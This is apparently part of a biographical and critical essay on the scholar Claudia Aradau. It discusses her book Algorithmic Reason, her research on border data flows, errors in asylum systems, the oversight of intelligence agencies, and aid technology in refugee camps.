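Aradau and Blanke are more interested in friction, meaning actions that slow a technology down or redirect it. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to recognise objects in drone footage. Google withdrew from the project, although the news site The Intercept later reported that it was still working with the Pentagon on other AI.

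In a series of workshops, twenty teenagers received phones with an app that recorded what other apps were doing. The group saw from one participant's location data that the teenager had visited three university cities in two days. The teenager had been going to open days. The participants learned how much a company could infer about them without asking.

The Google letter fits the argument less well than Aradau and Blanke suggest. Its signatories included engineers, whom the guidelines already favour, and the people under the drones had no more say than before. Aradau and Blanke also say that a dispute like this neither succeeds nor fails but continues. That makes the claim hard to test, and it understates what the employees achieved, since they got Google to leave the project.

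Refusal goes further than friction. A person who refuses an algorithm asks whether anyone should use it, while audits and explanations usually assume that someone will. Guo Bing, a Chinese law professor, sued a safari park in Hangzhou that had replaced fingerprint checks at the entrance with facial recognition. The courts ordered the park to delete his facial data and repay his membership fee. He kept appealing because he wanted a ruling on whether a zoo may demand such data at all.

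Aradau and Blanke use the case to challenge the common view that nobody in China objects to surveillance. It is a fair point, but refusing a zoo is easier than refusing the government, and the Economist Intelligence Unit reported that Guo had no objection to government scans in the public interest. Aradau and Blanke think such reports play down the Chinese lawsuits. They see friction, refusal and resistance as forms of dispute with no sharp boundaries between them, and think public disputes can make how algorithms are governed more democratic.

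### Choosing between errors

Many public disputes about algorithms are about mistakes. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested three commercial systems that classify faces by gender, and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Microsoft, which made one of the systems, later said it had cut its error rates for people with darker skin by up to 20 times. Aradau and Blanke see a drawback in such fixes, because a company can treat discrimination as a fault, repair it and carry on without anyone asking whether the system should exist.

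They also point out that engineers optimise errors, choosing the mix that suits the purpose, rather than trying to remove them all. LinkedIn would rather let some fake accounts through than block genuine members, who might leave. Police who scan a crowd for a few wanted people may accept many false matches to avoid missing one of them. The software can be equally good in both cases, but in the second its errors harm innocent passers-by. Which errors to accept is therefore a political choice.

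In a later handbook entry, *Error* (2025), Aradau traces the problem to the nineteenth century. Astronomers had found that measurement errors follow a regular curve, with the best estimate in the middle. The Belgian mathematician Adolphe Quetelet applied the curve to human beings, so that the average man became the standard and people who differed from him looked like errors. Something similar can still happen in Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, where people with damaged fingerprints may not get an identity number and may then lose access to services that require one.

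Aradau suggests asking "how is error?" instead of "what is error?", to find out which errors attract attention and how people contest them. She concludes that critics cannot base their case on accuracy or truth, because no biometric system can be perfect. But one of her own examples suggests otherwise. In 1983 the trade union at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, opposed lie detector tests on the ground that they cleared one in four guilty people and wrongly accused half of the innocent. This is a strong argument about accuracy, because a test can be much too inaccurate to use even if no perfect test exists.

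### Reception

*Algorithmic Reason* won the 2023 best book award of the ISA section that Aradau had earlier chaired, according to King's College London.

In *Anti-Solutionism and Anti-Formalism in Global Algorithmic Governance Studies*, the international lawyer Rebecca Mignot-Mahdavi (2024) warmly recommended the book to her own discipline but thought that Aradau and Blanke had not always spelled out its main claims. She identified an anti-solutionist claim, that technology is not an object for experts to fix, and an anti-formalist claim, that guidelines and toolkits can govern people as effectively as binding law.

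On the second claim, Mignot-Mahdavi is closer to Aradau and Blanke than she suggests. She attributes to them the view that ethical guidelines are weak because they lack the force of law. In the book, Aradau and Blanke report this as the view of people who favour legal regulation, then ask what the guidelines do. They answer that guidelines shape how engineers and companies behave, which is largely Mignot-Mahdavi's own position.

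Mignot-Mahdavi's other objection is more damaging. Aradau and Blanke argue that older statistics could combine individuals into a population but could hardly get back from the average to the individual, and that algorithms transcend this divide. Mignot-Mahdavi replies that a system meant to monitor everyone individually strengthens the divide, and that Foucault had already described this ambition in his history of the prison. The SKYNET case partly supports her, because the NSA needed a whole population's phone records to make Zaidan stand out but was still looking for individuals. It seems safer to say that algorithms make it easier to move between the population and the individual, and in more cautious passages Aradau and Blanke speak only of a promise to transcend the divide.

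She also asked whether they needed the concept of algorithmic reason. A simpler explanation would be that the same consultants and software companies sell similar products to everyone, which would fit well with the trade fairs that Aradau and Blanke attended. The concept has to explain something more, such as why buyers find the promise convincing even after public failures. Aradau and Blanke contributed to *Reading Algorithmic reason* (2024), a forum on the book in the journal *Political Geography*, as did Mignot-Mahdavi. It is unconfirmed whether they answered her objections there.

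The political geographer Louise Amoore sees machine learning as creating a new political order. Aradau and Blanke take the more moderate view that algorithmic reason exists alongside older ways of governing, including statistics and the market thinking of neoliberalism. Their Chicago example supports this view, since police were using beats and hotspots long before machine learning. But their view is also much harder to prove wrong, because almost any mixture of old and new would count as "distinctive" without being a rupture.

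## Research on borders and surveillance, 2019 to 2026

While writing *Algorithmic Reason* with Blanke, Aradau also led a research project on data at Europe's borders, known as SECURITY FLOWS. The book later counted among the project's results. The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of academic research, supported the project with a Consolidator Grant, which helps established researchers build up a team. The amount of the grant is unconfirmed.

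### Following the data

Aradau's project set out to follow border data from place to place and see what happened to it on the way, rather than study a single database or agency. "Flows" are the movements of data, and "frictions" are the obstacles that data meets. For example, an officer on a Greek island might take a man's fingerprints and write down his name when he lands. When the man applies for asylum in Germany months later, the caseworker might find the fingerprints but not the interview notes, or find his name spelled differently. A researcher who studied only the Greek office or only the German one would miss this. *Data-driven border security*, on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of the research it funds, describes the project's aims.

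The original plan covered the Mediterranean migration routes, the routes leading to them from Morocco, Niger and Turkey, and return routes. *Why more data is not the panacea for border security*, a later CORDIS article on the results, lists France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom as the countries where the team followed the data. How much work the team did outside Europe is unconfirmed.

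The researchers accompanied lawyers and NGOs in their daily work, and interviewed border authorities, grassroots organisations and migrants. They also read court cases, policy guidelines and training materials. Lucrezia Canzutti was a research associate on the project, according to her King's College London page. Sarah Perret, Ana Valdivia and Blanke co-wrote some of its main publications.

King's College London dates the *Security Flows* grant from 2019 to 2024, which matches the project's stated length of five years. But the last reporting period ran from December 2023 to 31 May 2025. If the three earlier periods also lasted eighteen months each, the project began in June 2019 and ended a year late. The most likely explanation is that the project was extended by a year and King's still shows the original dates. Neither the extension nor a reason for it is confirmed.

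According to the final report, CORDIS's *Enacting border security in the digital age*, the team had produced more than 20 journal articles and book chapters, as well as *Algorithmic Reason*. It had also edited two special issues of journals, was preparing a third, and had taken part in more than 50 conferences, workshops and public events.

### The case for more data, and against it

European officials want more data at borders. As CORDIS summarises their case, information can be missed when it sits in fragmented and complicated databases. The EU has responded with an "interoperability" programme that connects its existing databases and adds three new ones. Frontex, the EU's border agency, also warns that some people use fake birth certificates to obtain genuine passports, or travel on the passport of someone who looks like them. A guard may not notice either trick, but a fingerprint check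 against a shared database might reveal it.

Aradau's team found that often nobody collected the data, those who did failed to share it, or the people who received it could not read it. Some records were on paper and hard to combine with digital ones. National authorities took fingerprints both for their own databases and for Eurodac, the EU's database for asylum applications, and sometimes recorded the two sets separately. Aradau also criticised newer sources, such as migrants' phones and social media accounts, because what officials find there "can be false, out of date or unintelligible".

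Officials could quote these findings in support of interoperability, because scattered and incomplete records are a reason to connect databases. Aradau's argument about errors is stronger. Once databases are connected, a wrong nationality in one file can turn up in every office that deals with the person. The final report notes that vulnerable people often lack the money and help to get such an error corrected.

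It is harder to tell how common the mistakes are. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency reported that Eurodac rejected about 54,300 sets of fingerprints in 2016 because their quality was too low. Officers had therefore collected a lot of unusable data, but the system caught it. The rate is unclear without the total number of sets.

Aradau made three proposals for digital technology in policing and migration. She proposed that assemblies of experts and citizens, including people who have been through the border system, judge whether a technology is necessary and what it does. She also said authorities should consider the resources a technology will take up, and called for closer scrutiny of dealings between European agencies and private companies.

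"Neither opaque nor transparent" (2022), by Valdivia, Aradau, Blanke and Perret, examines the contracts awarded by two EU agencies, Frontex and eu-LISA, the second of which runs the EU's large border and migration databases. The researchers built a dataset of the contracts, drew the companies as a network and then read the tender documents closely. They thought that critics of algorithms, who usually complain of secrecy and ask for transparency, framed the choice too simply. They called their approach data feminist, meaning that it looks for inequalities of power and for work that usually goes unnoticed, including their own coding.

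They concluded that combining the two methods could make datafication at the border "intelligible", not just visible. It is hard to see which companies repeatedly work together by reading contracts one at a time, and a network diagram without the documents doesn't show what they are building. The combined method is useful for finding out who builds the border and on what terms. It can't show how often a finished system misidentifies someone, so it can only supplement technical audits.

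### Errors and fakes

Non-knowledge had been part of Aradau's work since her 2013 article on trafficking data. The idea draws on research into the deliberate production of ignorance, such as tobacco companies spreading doubt about the dangers of smoking. Migration scholars have found similar forms of ignorance at borders. Enrica Rigo pointed out that statistics on border crossings never show how many times the same person crossed. Katerina Rozakou described Greek officials who did not record refugees at all, and argued that this was a way of governing rather than a failure to govern.

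In "The politics of (non-)knowledge at Europe's borders" (2022), Aradau and Perret also examined error and fakery. They used documents from EU agencies, a complaint to the European Ombudsman and a court case. They placed these side by side, without comparing them systematically, to see who is allowed to make mistakes and who is suspected of lying.

Their material on error came from the European Asylum Support Office (EASO), which helped member states to process asylum claims. In 2017 EASO introduced a form for checking the quality of asylum interviews, with ratings from "correct" to "significant error". An interview could count as high quality with minor errors in up to a fifth of its ratings, if it had no significant ones. EASO thus treated error as a normal part of the work and as something trained staff could measure and reduce.

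In April 2018 the NGO Advocates Abroad complained to the Ombudsman about EASO's interviews in Greece. In one, a caseworker questioned a young man, Mr X, over two days and asked him inappropriate questions about his sexuality. The NGO called this abuse, while EASO called it "a severe error of judgment". The Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, also described it as an error. She found maladministration and asked for better procedures. By then the authorities had deported Mr X, on the same day that EASO sent its late reply, and he was missing and feared dead. EASO said it had no mandate to seek his return, and O'Reilly agreed.

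Aradau and Perret argue that the change from "abuse" to "error" mattered because abuse implies a wrongdoer and a victim, while an organisation can learn from an error. EASO changed its procedures, but nobody did anything for Mr X. The argument is convincing, although it doesn't follow that the word caused the outcome. O'Reilly could have kept the word "abuse" and still had no power to bring him back.

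The court case was about Mohammed Bilali, who had applied for asylum in Austria. He consistently said that he was stateless and came from Tindouf, a refugee camp in Algeria for people from Western Sahara. The Austrian asylum office decided that he was probably Algerian. It refused him asylum but gave him subsidiary protection, a lesser status, because of conditions in Algeria. Later it decided that he was Moroccan, withdrew the protection and ordered his return to Morocco.

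EU law lets a state withdraw protection from someone who obtained it by lying. The Austrian office had disbelieved Bilali, got his nationality wrong, and then corrected its mistake by withdrawing his protection. Nobody had shown that he lied, so an Austrian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a state could also withdraw protection because of its own mistake. The judges said that it could, because he had never qualified for the status, whoever was to blame.

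Aradau and Perret conclude from the two cases that officials can make mistakes and correct them, while migrants can only be authentic or fake. A wrong date of birth is a slip when an official writes it down, but may be seen as a lie when it comes from an applicant. They suggest extending the right to make mistakes to migrants, as a claim to equal humanity.

The suggestion is good, and more practical than its philosophical wording implies, because an interviewer could ask about a discrepancy before treating it as deceit. But the evidence is too limited to support a rule about all officials and all migrants. The Bilali case partly counts against such a rule, because the EU judges accepted that Bilali had not misled anyone. They recognised a third possibility, that an honest applicant can have a false file, but gave him no protection for being honest.

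### Suspicion, cruelty and the work of applying

Aradau and Canzutti also wrote about the treatment of asylum seekers in "Asylum, Borders, and the Politics of Violence: From Suspicion to Cruelty" (2022). The subtitle shifts the focus from the disbelief Bilali faced to the harm asylum systems do.

In a later article, Canzutti and Aradau examined the "invisible data work" of asylum, the effort migrants put into gathering, managing and presenting information about themselves, often without the tools or support they need. An applicant might have to keep papers dry on a sea crossing, recover photographs from a broken phone and put everything in an order that a lawyer can follow. No agency pays for this work or counts it, but asylum decisions depend on it. CORDIS presents the concept as one of the project's main contributions. It also corrects an impression that *Algorithmic Reason* can leave,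 since much of the data at borders comes from documents that people carry, with no algorithm involved.

"The Burden of Data", a 2023 report by Thais Lobo and Aradau, is about digital evidence in asylum and immigration court cases. CORDIS lists it among the project's publications.

### GUARDINT and the oversight of intelligence agencies

From 2019 Aradau also led the King's team in GUARDINT, a project on who supervises the intelligence services. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed how widely agencies collected and shared data across borders. Interface's *Oversight and Intelligence Networks* explains that the bodies meant to control these agencies were largely national and often poorly equipped. A German parliamentary committee, for instance, can question the German service but has no authority over a foreign agency that supplies that service with data.

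The five partners were King's, Sciences Po in Paris, Jean Moulin University in Lyon, the WZB social science centre in Berlin and the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, now called interface. They received money through the Open Research Area, a scheme in which each national funder pays for its own country's researchers. Britain's Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) funded King's, but the amount is unconfirmed. The French funder gave €399,802, according to Didier Bigo's *Oversight and intelligence networks*. The joint research ran from January 2019 to December 2022, but the funders' records differ. The French grant began in December 2018 and was to last 36 months, while *GUARDINT Oversight and intelligence networks*, the record from the German funder DFG, gives 2018 to 2023.

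In King's College London's *International intelligence* (2019), Aradau said that digital technologies had made surveillance "both more pervasive but also more invisible". She called oversight a necessary part of democratic life. The partners later opened a public database of laws, court decisions and official reports on intelligence oversight, which Statewatch announced in *New database on the oversight of intelligence agencies in Europe* (2021).

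The King's team studied disputes, especially legal ones. GUARDINT's *Oversight and intelligence networks* describes the starting point as "tests", meaning public challenges that the accused have to answer. If a campaign group takes an agency to court over bulk interception, the government can no longer just refuse to comment. It has to argue that the practice is lawful or necessary, and its opponents can attack those arguments. Aradau and Emma Mc Cluskey, the team's postdoctoral researcher, wrote about such disputes in "Making surveillance unacceptable?", which King's College London dates to 2021. In this approach, the acceptability of surveillance is something that people argue over and can change.

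Aradau and Mc Cluskey later wrote an article with four GUARDINT colleagues on struggles over oversight in Germany, Britain and the United States. They objected to the common view that good oversight is a job for non-partisan experts who can keep secrets. They argued that oversight in practice is also public, transnational and contentious, though officials often don't accept these forms as legitimate.

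They are right that much of the pressure on the agencies comes from outside the official committees. But people can only dispute what they know about, and they knew about the surveillance Snowden revealed because he broke the law. An expert with access to secret files could in principle find an abuse before it leaks. So public disputes and closed committees probably depend on each other more than the argument for public oversight implies.

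### Recent work and public statements on AI

Aradau received the 2023 Distinguished Scholar Award of the ISA's International Political Sociology section, according to King's College London. That September, DATAMIG, a European research network on migration data, began four years of work. Borders in Motion's *Data Matters* lists her as a member of the network. She also mentored Margie Cheesman for an ESRC fellowship at King's on digital technology in refugee aid, according to LISS DTP's *Dr Margie Cheesman*. No new grant or change of post is confirmed for 2026.

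The mentorship led to a joint essay in November 2025, *Technosocial Reproduction and Humanitarian Reason* (Cheesman and Aradau, 2025), which criticises aid organisations for "techno-hype", or favouring AI, biometrics and blockchains over cooking, water and transport. Its main example is Azraq, a camp in Jordan where Syrian women must have their irises scanned to receive food rations. A blockchain, a shared digital ledger, records the transactions. Aid agencies praise it as cheap and empowering, but the women have no app to check their balances and the payments come irregularly. So they keep paper receipts, write out budgets by hand and ask friends to help with the sums.

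Cheesman and Aradau describe this as "technosocial reproduction", the work of keeping life going with whatever technology is available. They want aid organisations to measure how much a new system exhausts the people who use it, as well as what it saves the organisation. That would be a fair test, but the essay doesn't carry it out. The essay shows that the blockchain leaves women with a lot of work, but not whether they had less before it was introduced.

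The authors say they want to avoid "both techno-hype and technophobia", and some of their examples involve little advanced technology. Refugees in a hangar at Berlin's former Tempelhof airport had no doors or light switches, and smuggled in hot plates because they were not allowed to cook.

Aradau has also spoken about AI to wider audiences, joining a panel on AI and society at the Humanists UK convention in Sheffield in June 2025. Humanists UK's *Over 500 humanists gather in Sheffield to champion reason, kindness, and hope* (2025) groups her with speakers who warned about algorithms and inequality, but doesn't quote her. That September, King's College London's *War over AI, not with AI* (2025) reported on a panel where she discussed AI and security with a computer scientist and a defence consultant from Deloitte.

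In the CORDIS article on SECURITY FLOWS, Aradau says her team challenges the belief that "AI speeds up processing to ensure border security". She also says that "the idea of data as a problem solver is dangerous", and worries that governments increasingly suppress and criminalise efforts to hold border authorities to account. She has made no known public statement on catastrophic risk from AI or on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.
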